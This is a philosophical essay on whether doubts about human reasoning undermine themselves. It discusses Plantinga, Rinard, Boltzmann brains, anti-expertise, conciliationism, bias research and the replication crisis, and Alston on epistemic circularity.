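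In the version that Machuca discusses, Plantinga claims only that we should be agnostic about this probability. That may seem too weak to cause trouble. But imagine that someone owns a thermometer from a factory that tested its products for durability and never for accuracy. She may have no idea how likely it is to be accurate, and that is enough to stop her relying on it if she has no other thermometer to compare it with. Elsewhere, in *Evolution versus Naturalism*, Plantinga makes the bolder claim that P(R | N & E) is low. Either way, he thinks that a naturalist who sees this acquires an undercutting defeater for R, and with it a defeater for everything she believes, including N and E. So it is irrational for her to accept naturalism together with evolution, even if both are true. (Plantinga has a separate argument that naturalism is probably false.)

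Plantinga can make this argument without undermining himself because he doesn't accept naturalism. He argues that a naturalist's own commitments give her a reason to doubt her reasoning, and he doesn't share those commitments.

One reply is that selection would probably favour accurate perception and memory. Plantinga answers that this wouldn't extend to the faculties behind logic, mathematics and science, and that naturalism (N) and evolution (E) are theoretical beliefs of this kind. This answer may concede enough to weaken his argument, because scientists test theories against what they see and remember. If perception and memory are reliable, people have a way to check their theories. This is easy to miss when the reliability of all our faculties is expressed as a single claim, R.

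Plantinga also considers a cleverer reply. Suppose the naturalist comes to doubt R, the claim that her cognitive faculties are reliable. She used those same faculties to work out the argument against R, so she should doubt the argument too. But then she no longer has a good reason to doubt R, and it is hard to see what is irrational about her position.

Plantinga answers that the naturalist is then back where she started. She trusts her faculties again and still accepts naturalism and evolution, so the argument again gives her a reason to doubt that her faculties are reliable. That reason undermines itself as before, so she regains her trust, and the argument then applies to her once more. After a few rounds, he writes, we may be excused for giving up and "joining Hume in a game of backgammon".

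A doubt that undermines itself doesn't thereby restore the trust it removed. Suppose a woman learns that her drinking water contained a drug that ruins most people's reasoning without their noticing. She infers that her reasoning is probably ruined, then sees that this inference is suspect too. She would be foolish to conclude from this that her reasoning must be fine. Machuca mentions that the philosopher Andrew Moon defends the general point that an argument can defeat itself and still defeat the beliefs it was aimed at.

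The loop may arise partly from treating belief as all or nothing. Suppose a naturalist starts out 90% confident in R, that the argument would lower her confidence by 60 percentage points if she trusted it completely, and that she trusts the argument exactly as much as she trusts her faculties. At 90% she takes off 54 points and drops to 36%. At 36% she takes only about 22 points off the original 90, so she goes back up to 68%. The next figures are 49% and 61%, and the swings keep shrinking until she settles at about 56%, where her confidence r satisfies r = 0.9 − 0.6r. So a person with degrees of confidence can reach a stable level. But 56% is a low level of trust to have in all one's faculties together, and she has to trust the arithmetic to get there. The model also requires a figure for the argument's force, which an agnostic about Plantinga's probability doesn't have.

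### Borrowed premises

So far, the sceptic in the evolutionary argument has believed its premises and wanted to establish its conclusion. Machuca describes a more careful sceptic, who takes the premises from people who trust human reasoning and shows them what follows from them. Mathematicians do much the same in a proof by contradiction. To show that there is no largest prime number, they suppose, without believing it, that there is one, and derive an absurdity. Machuca cites W. V. O. Quine, who wrote that a sceptic is "quite within his rights in assuming science in order to refute science".

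If this is right, the collapse of the evolutionary argument is a problem for the people who accepted its premises. They reasoned as carefully as they could, concluded that they had no justification for trusting their reasoning, and then found that this conclusion removed their grounds for believing it. Machuca suggests, only as a possibility, that the fault lies in human reason, which may tend to undermine itself when people push it far enough. He suspends judgement, but says that this is simply how he reacts and that he can't say whether it is the correct response.

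The reply shows that the sceptic doesn't contradict herself. But a proof by contradiction shows only that at least one of its assumptions must be rejected, and someone who believes in evolution will usually find it easier to give up premise 3 than her trust in reasoning. Machuca points out that if she instead suspends judgement on premise 3, she must also suspend judgement on whether her faculties are reliable, though that seems to follow only if evolution was her sole reason for trusting them. He also compares the situation to the logical paradoxes, but the comparison may not help the sceptic much. Most logicians who study "This sentence is false" conclude that some principle about truth needs revising, and very few conclude that logic is worthless.

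A sceptic who borrows premises without asserting them has no argument against someone who rejects one of them, and she cannot claim that human reasoning is in fact unreliable.

### Rinard's argument against the sceptic

The same method can work in the other direction. In *Reasoning one's Way out of Skepticism*, Rinard tries to change the sceptic's mind using only premises that a sceptic could accept. Most philosophers who write about scepticism assume that argument cannot persuade a convinced sceptic, and they aim to stop other people from becoming sceptics.

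She begins with the usual argument for doubting the external world. A person's only evidence is how the world appears to them, and it would appear exactly the same if they were a bodiless brain in a vat, fed false experiences. Neither possibility deserves more belief than the other in advance, so they aren't justified in believing that they are not a brain in a vat. Since a bodiless brain has no hands, they aren't justified in believing that they have hands either.

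Rinard then changes the story so that the people who keep the brain can afford to run it for only one minute, and they equip it with false memories of a whole life. A person's only evidence about the past is how she seems to remember it, and she would seem to remember the same things if she were this brain. Someone who accepted the argument about the external world has no good reason to reject the one about the past, since the premises match one for one. So she has to doubt nearly everything she believes about the past.

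Doubt about the past leads to doubt about complex reasoning, by which Rinard means any reasoning too long to hold in mind all at once. A person who finishes a long proof sees the conclusion and seems to remember working through the steps. Rinard imagines Candace, who correctly completes such an argument and then learns that she has taken a drug that causes false memories. She can no longer trust her apparent memory of having gone through an argument, so she should suspend judgement on the conclusion unless she has another reason to believe it. Someone who doubts the whole past is in the same position with every long argument.

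The sceptic has now used a long argument to conclude that long arguments never justify anyone in believing their conclusions. When she accepts this conclusion, she can tell that she doesn't have all the steps in her head, so she believes it either because of a long argument or for no reason. On her own view, a long argument can't justify her belief, and the claim is far too surprising to be rational to believe without any argument. So she believes something while also believing that it isn't rational for her to believe it. Rinard holds that no rational person does this, and calls the principle Anti-Denouncement.

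Rinard gives the example of Randall, who concludes after careful thought that his evidence does not justify believing that the stock market will return 8% a year, but believes it anyway and invests his savings. Randall does seem irrational. But Anti-Denouncement rules out epistemic akrasia in every case, and defenders of level-splitting, such as Lasonen-Aarnio and Weatherson, would not accept it as a general rule. Rinard acknowledges this, and claims only that her argument should persuade a sceptic who agrees with her on this and a few other disputed points.

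Someone might object by imagining a person just like the sceptic except that she can hold the entire argument in her head at once. The argument isn't complex for her, so she can accept it without undermining herself. And if people should generally believe what a cleverer version of themselves would believe, ordinary people should be sceptics too. Rinard replies that this principle of deference has exceptions. For example, the cleverer person would believe that such a clever person exists, but that is no reason for anyone else to believe it. Nor should people copy a belief if doing so would put them in a self-undermining position that the cleverer person avoids. This seems a reasonable answer about what ordinary people should believe. But if the argument undermines itself for one thinker and not another only because one can keep more in mind, then its undermining itself can hardly be evidence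 that its conclusion is false.

Rinard also argues that the sceptic can't avoid the problem by suspending judgement. If she suspends judgement about the external world, she must also suspend it about the past and about long arguments. But if she is confident that suspending judgement is rational, her confidence depends on a long argument. If she suspends judgement about whether it is rational, she violates a principle Rinard calls Endorsement, which says that a rational person who takes any attitude to a claim, including suspending judgement, believes that the attitude is rational. Rinard thinks rationality can't forbid every possible attitude, so she concludes that it requires people to believe scepticism is false.

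She adds that people who reach this position don't have to go round a loop like Plantinga's. The sceptical premises will still seem plausible to them, but they now know what follows from accepting them and can decline to do so again.

### Satta's and Janvid's objections

Satta, in *Reasoning One's Way Back into Skepticism*, gives the sceptic three ways to resist. One is to doubt only that people have *knowledge* of the external world, while allowing that they have justified beliefs about it. Many sceptics hold this view because they think knowledge requires a certainty that people hardly ever have. Such a sceptic can still rely on her memory, and therefore on long arguments, so Rinard's chain of reasoning cannot begin. This reply is correct, but doubt that allows justified beliefs is much milder than the sweeping doubt at issue here.

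Satta's sceptic could also say that she cares about having true beliefs, and about being rational only so far as it helps her have them. Rinard hasn't shown that following her principles makes anyone's beliefs more accurate. The sceptic thinks her evidence favours scepticism, and nobody has pointed out a mistake in how she read it, so she may as well remain a sceptic.

Satta denies that this lets people dismiss every charge of irrationality. In his version of Randall's case, Randall relies on a complicated financial model that he doesn't understand, so he has an excellent reason to think he may have misread his evidence. But the sceptic who has followed Rinard's chain to the end seems to be in a similar position. She holds that long arguments justify nothing, yet a long argument persuaded her that the evidence favours scepticism. Even if she cares only about truth, she has no reason left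 to think that her scepticism is true.

Satta's last suggestion is better. He argues that suspending judgement is the default, the attitude people should take when they have no good reason for any other. He draws on the philosopher A. K. Flowerree, who points out that people who believe or disbelieve something are making a claim about what the world is like, whereas people who suspend judgement aren't. If that is right, there is no obvious reason to hold suspension to the same standard as belief, and the sceptic can reject Endorsement. Satta adds that Rinard requires the sceptic to disbelieve something even when, as far as the sceptic can tell, her evidence doesn't count against it. He considers this at least as strange as suspending judgement without being sure that one should.

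Rinard objects that a person who suspends judgement so widely has no idea why she is doing it. Satta replies that she can still go through the considerations and understand them, even if she isn't confident that they are correct. Suspending judgement this widely therefore seems possible, but a person who does so no longer claims that human reasoning is unreliable.

In *The False Hope of Self-Undermining Arguments against Skepticism*, Janvid (2025) raises four objections to Rinard. One targets a step in her chain of reasoning. Another distinguishes rationality from justification. The distinction matters because showing that two beliefs can't rationally be held together doesn't show which of them, if either, is unjustified.

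Janvid also objects that Rinard never shows what is wrong with the sceptical arguments, which leaves them as threatening as before. Rinard agrees that she doesn't identify a false premise, and compares herself to G. E. Moore, who rejected scepticism because it conflicts with common sense. She replies that people can know they should reject a conclusion before they know where the argument for it went wrong. For example, someone shown a proof that 1 equals 2 should reject it even before finding the division by zero. But in that case we have an independent reason to think the conclusion is false, whereas Rinard offers only a reason to think we can't rationally accept the sceptical conclusion.

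Janvid's remaining objection is that even if Rinard has found something self-undermining in scepticism, a sceptic of the ancient kind, such as Sextus, who asserts nothing and suspends judgement, can treat this as further support for that attitude. Given this objection and Satta's point about suspension, Rinard has a good case against people who *believe* that all long reasoning is worthless, but a weaker one against people who merely suspend judgement about whether it is.

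### Boltzmann brains

Some theories in physics predict a version of the brain in a vat, so physicists have to take the idea seriously. The expansion of the universe is speeding up. If this continues forever in the simplest way, the universe will become almost empty but keep a tiny temperature. At any temperature above absolute zero, particles sometimes come together by chance. The probability of such a fluctuation falls exponentially with the drop in entropy, or disorder, that it requires, and a single brain requires a far smaller drop than a planet full of evolved life. Over an infinite time, brains that formed by chance would therefore vastly outnumber brains that evolved. Cosmologists call them Boltzmann brains, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann. Some of them would exactly match a living person's brain and would have false memories of having studied physics.

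The physicist Sean Carroll (2017), in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad*, argues that we should reject theories on which most observers are brains formed by chance. He objects to the reasoning that leads to such theories. He doesn't think that observation rules them out, because a chance brain in the same state as a person looking at an orderly world would seem to see one too. Suppose a cosmologist infers such a theory from telescope data. According to the theory, she is almost certainly a chance brain, whose memories of telescope data have nothing to do with any telescope. So if she believes the theory, she loses her reason for believing it. Carroll calls such theories *cognitively unstable*, meaning that they cannot both be true and be justifiably believed. He recommends giving them a prior probability (the probability before looking at the evidence) of zero, or very close to it.

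The argument doesn't show that brains won't form by chance in the distant future. That depends on physics, for example on whether the present state of the universe decays before they have had time to form, and not on whether anybody could justifiably believe the answer. If such brains do form, an evolved astronomer with a good telescope might work out the correct theory and still be unable to tell herself apart from her chance copies.

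Evidence cannot settle the matter in the usual way either. Suppose an ordinary cosmology and one full of Boltzmann brains both make it certain that somebody has exactly the experiences a given cosmologist is having now. If her only evidence is that somebody has these experiences, it favours neither cosmology, and if she started at 50% for each, she stays there. This is the premise about neutral evidence from Rinard's sceptical argument, applied to cosmology. It explains why Carroll has to build his objection into the prior probability, where it looks more like a decision about how to do science than a discovery about the universe.

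The decision is still sensible. Boltzmann brains deserve more attention than other sceptical scenarios only because physics seemed to predict them. If a cosmologist takes that prediction seriously enough to distrust her physics, she loses that reason, and the idea that she is a brain formed by chance becomes only as likely as the idea that she is a brain in a vat. She can't refute either idea, but she has no particular reason to believe them.

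### What self-refutation establishes

Someone who reasons her way to the claim that human reasoning never justifies any belief cannot be justified in believing it if it is true. If the claim is false, she might conceivably have misleading evidence for it, but she would then hold a belief that she also believes is unjustified, which is epistemic akrasia. So she can be justified in believing the claim only if it is false and some akratic beliefs are justified.

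Whether doubt about human reasoning refutes itself depends on how severe the doubt is as well as how much it covers. Someone might conclude that one in ten of the conclusions people reach by reasoning is false. This doubt covers all human reasoning, including her own, but it doesn't refute itself. If she treats her conclusion as a typical one and applies the recalibration rule, she should be 90% confident in it. If she had concluded that nine in ten are false, the same rule would leave her 10% confident in that conclusion, and she could no longer believe it.

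Showing that doubt about all human reasoning undermines itself does not support the claim that human reasoning is reliable. A member of a species that reasoned badly about almost everything could still correctly point out that doubting all of the species' reasoning is self-undermining.

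## Whether limited doubts about human reasoning also defeat themselves

Few people who distrust human judgement distrust all of it. They say that eyewitnesses are too sure of themselves, or that investors can't pick shares, but they still trust arithmetic and their own eyes. Such limited doubts leave plenty of reasoning to rely on, so they don't have to undermine themselves as sweeping doubt does. Some still do, such as a philosophical argument that no philosophical belief is justified.

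A limited doubt defeats itself only if its evidence depends on the reasoning it questions. Suppose researchers compare witnesses' accounts of a robbery with a video of it. The researchers have to trust their own eyes, but they can replay the video as often as they like, and their doubt is about frightened people who saw a face once. If they knew who the robber was only because another frightened witness had told them, their doubt would apply to their own evidence. It would still have to be fairly severe to defeat itself, as a sweeping doubt would.

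A doubt that passes the test may still be mistaken, for example because the researchers might have mislabelled the recordings. But a critic would have to find something wrong with the evidence, and couldn't dismiss the doubt just because humans had arrived at it.

### Believing that one is wrong

The narrowest doubt a person can have about her judgement concerns a single question, and here she seems to risk plain contradiction. The philosopher Roy Sorensen calls someone an *anti-expert* about a claim p if either she believes p and p is false, or she doesn't believe p and p is true. It is easy to believe this of other people. Sorensen pointed out in 1988 that a consistent person who knows what she believes can't believe it of herself:

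- Suppose she believes p. She knows that she does, so she can rule out the second possibility, on which she doesn't. That leaves the first, on which p is false. But she believes that p is true.
- Suppose she doesn't believe p. She knows this too, so she can rule out the first possibility. That leaves the second, on which p is true. So to believe that she is an anti-expert she would have to accept p, and she doesn't.

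Andy Egan and Adam Elga extended the result in 2005 to degrees of confidence, and to people who know their own beliefs well but not perfectly. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows that even a mild doubt can conflict with a person's confidence. A woman is more than 99% confident of q and knows it. She also wants to allow a chance of more than 5% that she is badly wrong, meaning that she is nearly certain of q although it is false, or nearly certain that it is false although it is true. She can rule out the second case because she knows that she is nearly certain of q. She must therefore give q a chance of more than 5% of being false, which leaves her less than 95% confident of it. In general, she can't think it more likely that she is wrong about q than that q is false.

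Egan and Elga conclude that someone with strong evidence of her own anti-expertise should change her belief rather than believe that she is an anti-expert. They also discuss a teacher who learns that his memory is getting worse, which lowers his confidence that a certain student is called Sarah from 99% to 90%. Then he hears someone call her Kate. If that is ten times as likely when her name isn't Sarah, his confidence drops to about 47%. Had he still been 99% sure, it would have dropped only to about 91%. Taking his poor memory into account therefore makes him respond more strongly to new evidence.

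Roush, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, replies that this doesn't explain why he went from 99% to 90%, which is the step that needed explaining. She thinks a person with evidence of her own unreliability has three options, all of them bad. If the person admits that she is unreliable and changes her belief for that reason, she is incoherent. If she changes her belief without admitting it, she has no justification for the change. If she does neither, she is ignoring evidence. Egan and Elga suggest that the person should believe only that she *has been* an anti-expert. Roush answers that a past fault gives the person no reason to revise her belief now.

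I don't think this answer is right when the present belief is the old one carried over. A shopkeeper who learns that her till added up wrongly this morning has good reason to recheck those totals, even if somebody has since repaired the till. In the same way, a person can treat the confidence she has just formed as a reading from a faulty instrument and correct it, as Roush's own recalibration rule requires. The contradiction arises only if she accepts the doubt and leaves her belief unchanged.

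Christensen's *Akratic (Epistemic) Modesty* gives an extreme case. Chen has strong evidence that she has taken a drug that makes people get logic problems wrong 90% of the time while they feel perfectly clear-headed. If she studies an argument and it seems invalid to her, she should be fairly confident that it is valid. Once she reverses her verdict, she no longer holds the belief she had reason to think wrong.

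Chen's doubt passes the test because she learned about the drug from other people, not by solving logic problems. It would fail if her only evidence of having taken the drug were a long logical deduction she had just worked out herself.

### Conciliationism applied to itself

Conciliationists advise becoming less confident when an equally competent person disagrees, and in simple cases this seems obviously right. *More Hope for Conciliationism* (Justin 2025) describes two equally good copy-editors who count the mistakes in the same article. One finds 76 and the other 70. Suppose that in the past they have both been right 80% of the time, agreed on a wrong count 10% of the time, and disagreed 10% of the time, with each of them right in half of the disagreements. Before they compare counts, each should be 85% confident in her own. When they find that they disagree, each should drop to 50%,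 because she has been right in half of their past disagreements.

Philosophers who defend conciliationism usually apply it to much harder questions, including philosophical ones, and many competent philosophers think conciliationism itself is false. Dixon describes the resulting problem in *No Hope for Conciliationism*. If equally competent people recognise that they disagree about a claim, they should suspend belief in it. Equally competent people recognise that they disagree about conciliationism, so they should suspend belief in it.

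This shows only that a person who follows conciliationism shouldn't currently believe it, not that it is false. Critics also make the stronger objection that conciliationism gives contradictory instructions. Christensen explains this objection with two philosophers, Alma and Bento. Alma is a conciliationist who is 90% confident of physicalism, the view that everything is physical. Bento, whom she considers her equal, rejects physicalism, so she lowers her confidence to 50%. Bento then mentions that he also rejects conciliationism and holds a *steadfast* view, on which other people's philosophical opinions are no reason to change one's own. Alma lowers her confidence in conciliationism to 50% as well.

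She now has to ask whether she was right to lower her confidence in physicalism to 50%. She was if conciliationism is true, but if Bento's view of disagreement is true, she should have stayed at 90%. She gives each view an even chance, so her best estimate of the confidence she ought to have is 70%. If her confidence should match that estimate, conciliationism requires her to be 50% confident and also, indirectly, 70% confident.

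### Elga's exemption

Elga (2010), in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree*, accepts that the unrestricted view gives incoherent advice. He proposes that people should shift toward the views of equally competent critics on many subjects, but not on how to respond to disagreement. If Alma follows this version, she moves to 50% on physicalism and remains confident in her conciliationism, so the contradiction goes away.

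An obvious objection is that the exemption is arbitrary. Elga replies with a story in which *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that rates products, has rated itself the best consumer magazine for 28 years in a row. A reader accuses the editors of making an exception for themselves. They answer that when they recommend a toaster, they present the recommendation as a good one, and they can't consistently do that while saying that a rival magazine's contrary advice is better. So they have to rate themselves first. Elga thinks the same holds for any fundamental rule about what to believe.

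This shows why the editors can't both recommend their toaster and recommend a rival magazine that advises against it. But the worst consumer magazine could give the same answer, so the answer is no evidence that the editors' tests are good. If the editors discovered that a rival's tests were better, they could stop publishing recommendations. Someone with a steadfast view could also use the same reasoning to exempt that view from criticism.

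The exemption also fits badly with the reason for conciliating. Alma defers to Bento on physicalism because he is as likely as she is to be right about hard philosophical questions. The significance of disagreement is also a hard philosophical question, and nothing about the subject makes Alma better at it than Bento. The philosopher John Pittard defends the exemption by arguing that, in a dispute about conciliationism, Alma can't defer both to Bento's belief and to his way of reasoning. Since she must fail to defer in one respect, he thinks she may stand firm. That may excuse her, but it gives her no reason to think that her view of disagreement is right rather than Bento's.

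### Following a rule while doubting it

Christensen once thought that cases like Alma's force people to violate an ideal of rationality. He now argues that conciliationism needs no exemption and doesn't force such a violation. The 70% figure in Alma's case came from assuming that her confidence must match her estimate of what is rational. He thinks this requirement, a ban on epistemic akrasia, is mistaken.

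His best example is Dara, a student whose professors all teach that only deductive reasoning is rational. They admit that inductive reasoning (expecting the future to resemble the past) usually leads to true beliefs, but say that rationality requires more. Dara has good reason to trust them about rationality, although they are wrong. It seems that he should still believe that his sandwich will nourish him and not poison him. He may suspect that this belief is irrational, but neither he nor his professors have any reason to suspect that it is false.

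Christensen then gives Bento a reason for his steadfast view. Bento thinks a rational person makes up her own mind, and that adopting other people's opinions is a failure of independence. Alma considers Bento the better philosopher, so this time she ends up 30% confident of physicalism and 30% confident of conciliationism. She thinks her low confidence in physicalism is probably irrational, since she didn't reach it independently, but also probably more accurate than her original 90%, because Bento is right more often than she is. Her position is odd, but she can hold it consistently.

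This works because Alma and Bento disagree about what rationality is. It might not work if they disagreed about which method leads to true beliefs, so Christensen considers that case too. Eva is 90% confident of physicalism and Felix is 10% confident. They are equally reliable, so Eva conciliates by moving to 50%. Felix then recommends following a monthly guide to philosophical opinion, which he considers more accurate than conciliating. The guide's figure for physicalism is 10%. Eva now thinks the two methods are equally accurate. Must she split the difference again, between 50% and 10%, and drop to 30%?

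If Felix got his opinion from the guide, she would be counting the same evidence twice. If he reached it separately, the guide is further evidence, and she should lower her confidence somewhat. In both cases, conciliationism properly stated gives one figure based on everything she knows, so it never requires both 50% and 30%. Christensen thinks Elga was right that a rule can't imply that the same degree of confidence is both rational and irrational. But this doesn't mean that people who follow the rule have to be certain of it.

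Knoks reaches a similar conclusion with formal logic in *Conciliatory reasoning, self-defeat, and abstract argumentation*. The model uses *default rules*, which permit a conclusion unless something interferes. One such rule lets a person conclude X if careful reasoning makes X seem true. Knoks applies the model to a restaurant bill in *Conciliatory views, higher-order disagreements, and defeasible logic*. A diner calculates that his share is $43, and the rule lets him conclude this. His friend, who is just as good at sums, gets $45. A further rule now excludes the first one, so the diner can no longer draw that conclusion. The disagreement is an undercutting defeater because it stops his calculation from supporting $43 without showing that $43 is wrong.

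One can write the problem of self-application in the same way. Let C be conciliationism, and take two rules:

- r₁: if careful reasoning makes C seem true, conclude C.
- r₂: if C is true and an equally competent person disputes C, exclude r₁.

A reasoner should apply every rule whose conditions are met and which nothing excludes, and no other rules. Suppose C seems true to her and a competent colleague disputes it. If she applies neither rule, she has left out r₁, which nothing excludes. If she applies only r₁, she concludes C, which meets the conditions for r₂, so she should apply that too. If she applies both, r₂ excludes r₁. She can't apply only r₂, because without r₁ she has no grounds for C. So none of the four options is acceptable. This is much like the loop in Plantinga's argument, where a naturalist's doubt removed its own grounds and then returned.

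Knoks deals with this by switching to a theory of how arguments attack and defeat one another, then adding degrees of confidence. On the resulting model, the conciliationist's instructions are consistent. She should sometimes give up her belief in conciliationism and still conciliate on the other question in dispute, which Knoks argues is perfectly reasonable. It does seem reasonable if one thinks in degrees, because a person whose confidence that disagreement matters has fallen to 50% still has a substantial reason to take notice of it.

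So the charge of contradiction probably fails. The weaker charge, that conciliationists shouldn't believe their own view, is harder to answer. Christensen accepts that if conciliationism is true, it is very plausible that nobody can now be rationally confident of it, because it has so many able critics. He says the same of physicalism and every other philosophical view that competent people dispute.

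### Dixon against Justin

Dixon argues that the weaker charge is enough to defeat conciliationism. Whatever defence a conciliationist offers, some competent philosopher will dispute one of its premises, and by her own standards she must then suspend belief in that premise. Elga's exemption has several critics, for example, so she can't rely on it. Philosophers rarely come to agree on large questions, so her position is unlikely to improve.

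Will Fleisher, another philosopher, has suggested that she could *endorse* conciliationism without believing it, as a scientist might work on a promising theory that is probably false. Dixon replies that philosophers also disagree about whether endorsement is the right attitude. He concludes that conciliationism almost certainly cannot be saved, and that people should think it is probably false.

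Justin objects that a person doesn't always have to suspend belief when competent critics disagree with her. On one version of conciliationism, she should move to a weighted average of everyone's confidence. If nine equally competent philosophers are each 80% confident of the view and a tenth is only 10% confident, the plain average is 73%, and all ten may keep believing it. The same is true of any premise they might use to defend it.

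That refutes the claim that *any* disagreement among equals defeats a belief, but it doesn't help much in practice, because the result depends on how many critics there are. With five philosophers at 80% and five at 10%, the average is 45%. Dixon anticipates the reply and says that lopsided cases are unlikely in philosophy, where surveys find opinion fairly evenly divided on many questions. Justin claims to have shown only that a version of conciliationism could survive, and that seems right.

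But Dixon's last step goes too far. If conciliationists can't justify believing their view, they should suspend judgement about it, since a view that nobody can justify may still be true. Competent philosophers also now disagree about Dixon's argument, so a conciliationist should be unsure whether it succeeds. She then lacks both a settled defence of her view and a settled reason to think it false.

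Conciliationism fails the test as a general theory because the evidence for it consists of philosophical arguments and intuitions about cases, which are judgements on which competent people disagree. The copy-editors' version passes because they can consult their record, and they find out who was right by checking the article again against the style guide.

### Whether experiments can show that people reason badly

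Psychologists have produced most of the evidence that people reason badly, and they relied on human reasoning to produce it. In *Can Human Irrationality Be Experimentally Demonstrated?* (1981), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that their experiments couldn't show ordinary people to be irrational.

A psychologist needs a standard of good reasoning to say that a person has reasoned badly. Cohen held that such standards come from human intuition. We judge particular inferences to be good or bad, then look for general principles that fit these judgements, much as a linguist works out a grammar from what native speakers find acceptable. A psychologist describing people's underlying ability to reason has to start from the same intuitions, so the account of that ability must match the standard. Cohen concluded that people make slips, as fluent speakers do, but that the ability itself must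 be sound.

Cohen didn't deny the experimental results. He thought some showed real illusions, which cause slips in particular conditions, and others showed only that participants hadn't learned some mathematics. In the remaining cases, he thought the experimenters had misapplied the right standard or used the wrong one.

One of Cohen's targets was a well-known problem about taxis. In a certain town, 85% of the taxis are blue and 15% are green. A taxi causes an accident at night, and a witness says it was green. In tests, he identifies the colour correctly 80% of the time. When asked how likely it is that the taxi was green, most people say about 80%. But in 100 such accidents, about 15 would involve green taxis, and the witness would call 12 of them green. The other 85 would involve blue taxis, and he would call 17 of those green. So he would be right in only 12 of the 29 cases in which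 he said "green", or 41%. Cohen replied that the people who answer 80% might well be right, because the share of green taxis in the town needn't have any bearing on this particular accident.

That is a reasonable complaint about the wording, which doesn't say whether blue and green taxis have accidents equally often. But checking accident records could settle the matter. If they showed that witnesses of this kind were right 41% of the time when they said "green", people who expected them to be right 80% of the time would be mistaken, whatever their intuitions. Cohen's argument is about whether people are rational by standards drawn from their own intuitions, so it doesn't answer doubts about their reliability, meaning how often they are right.

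The philosopher Stephen Stich attacked the link between intuition and good reasoning more directly, drawing on a 1980 paper he wrote with the psychologist Richard Nisbett. Some people accept the gambler's fallacy, the idea that a number which hasn't come up for a long time is due, even after careful thought. Henry Coppée taught it as a principle in a nineteenth-century logic textbook. If good reasoning is whatever fits people's considered intuitions, then for these people the gambler's fallacy is good reasoning. Stich and Nisbett took this as a reason to reject that account of good reasoning. A defender of Cohen could say that Coppée would have changed his mind with more reflection, but then the standard is what people would think after further reflection, and ordinary people may well fall short of it.

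The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West responded with data in *Individual Differences in Reasoning* (2000). If the errors were only slips, they should be scattered more or less at random. Stanovich and West found that students who made errors on one reasoning task tended to make them on others, and that on many tasks students with higher scores on the SAT, an American college admissions test, were more likely to give the standard answer. This suggests that the errors have a more lasting cause than inattention. It also gives some support to the standards psychologists use, since the people best placed to understand a problem tend to agree with them. But on problems like the one about the taxis, students with higher scores were no more likely to give the standard answer, so Cohen may have been right that some of the supposed fallacies were the experimenters' mistake.

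Bias research mostly does not defeat itself. It casts doubt on quick, intuitive answers to questions about probability, but the psychologists who count the wrong answers take their time and use arithmetic. Many participants can also follow the correction once somebody explains it.

### When the evidence for bias fails to replicate

But besides counting, psychologists decide which results to publish and when the data are convincing, and these judgements have turned out to be poor. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, reported repeating 100 studies published in three leading psychology journals in 2008. Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant effect (roughly, one that would be surprising if only chance were at work), but only 36% of the repetitions did. The effects in the repetitions were on average about half as large as in the originals.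 About 50% of the repetitions in cognitive psychology, the field closest to research on reasoning, found a significant effect, compared with about 25% in social psychology.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues objected in 2016 that some of the repetitions had used different methods or populations, and that some repetitions of true findings would fail by chance. This makes it hard to say how many of the original findings were false. The general shrinkage in the effects is harder to explain away. One would expect it if journals had mainly published the studies that happened to get striking results.

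The best-known biases have replicated more reliably than the average finding. The first Many Labs project, published in 2014, repeated studies of 13 effects with 36 groups of participants, more than 6,000 people in all. Ten effects replicated clearly, including four versions of *anchoring*, the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number the person just saw. In one version, participants estimated the distance from San Francisco to New York after reading either that it was more than 1,500 miles or that it was less than 6,000. Those who read the higher number gave higher estimates, and the anchoring effects were larger than in the original study. The gambler's fallacy also replicated. The two clear failures were studies of *priming*, in which a glimpse of a flag or of money was supposed to change people's political or social attitudes.

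The anchoring result is good evidence that the numbers affected people's answers, but weaker evidence of bias. Both statements about the distance were true, and someone who has no idea how far it is might reasonably take the number as a hint. Treating that as bias is the kind of mistake Cohen accused experimenters of making. A number with no bearing on the question is a better test, and a second Many Labs project used one in 2018. Participants predicted the sales of a smartphone called either the P97 or the P17. The original study had found that the number in the name influenced the predictions, but the much larger repetition found almost no effect. About half of the 28 findings that the project retested replicated.

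Other later evidence is more favourable to bias research. In 2020, Kai Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the main experiments behind prospect theory, an influential account of how people choose between gambles, with about 4,000 people in 19 countries. Most of the original patterns reappeared, though often more weakly. It seems safe to believe that the wording of a choice affects what people choose, but much less safe to believe that any stray number will distort an estimate.

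The failed replications are a reason to doubt some of the evidence for bias, but not all of it. Someone who cites them is relying on psychologists to show that psychologists are unreliable. Her doubt doesn't defeat itself if it is limited to small studies in which researchers could choose how to analyse the data after seeing them, because the replications generally used larger samples and fixed their analysis in advance, so that less depended on the researchers' judgement. But this limited doubt doesn't cover the biases that were successfully replicated in the same way. The failed replications are also evidence of poor human judgement, since trained researchers and reviewers had found the original studies convincing.

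### Which limited doubts survive

A doubt about human reasoning doesn't defeat itself if people can support it without the reasoning it questions, for example with a recording, a count, or a better experiment. Even doubt about philosophy can be supported this way. Christensen points out that philosophers defend many detailed views that can't be true together, so most of these views must be false. This conclusion takes some counting and very little philosophy, so a person can be confident that philosophers are often wrong, although she can't be nearly as confident of any philosophical theory about how to respond to this.

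This need not be a problem for every limited doubt. A person needs some principle to get from "I am often wrong about this" to "I should be less sure", but she doesn't need a general theory. People stopped relying on faulty scales long before anyone had a theory of higher-order evidence. Dixon notes that even some opponents of conciliationism find the restaurant case compelling. They can agree with its supporters that the two diners should work out the bill again, even if they disagree about why.

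## Whether human judgement can be used to check itself

Researchers can test an eyewitness's account against a video because they don't need the witness to tell them what the video shows. Nobody can test human judgement as a whole in this way. Anyone who tries to show that people reason well has to use human reasoning to choose evidence, draw an inference from it and decide that the inference is sound.

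Even a single faculty is hard to check without using it. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, imagines someone who sees a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. A friend can look too, but the friend also relies on sight. A camera can photograph the bird, but somebody has to look at the photograph. Other instruments could read the photograph and record the result, but somebody has to look at the last one. Similarly, people who have one AI system grade another must at some point judge a grader themselves. People who rely on their senses make successful predictions, and different observers usually agree, but neither fact provides an independent check, because people discover both by looking and listening.

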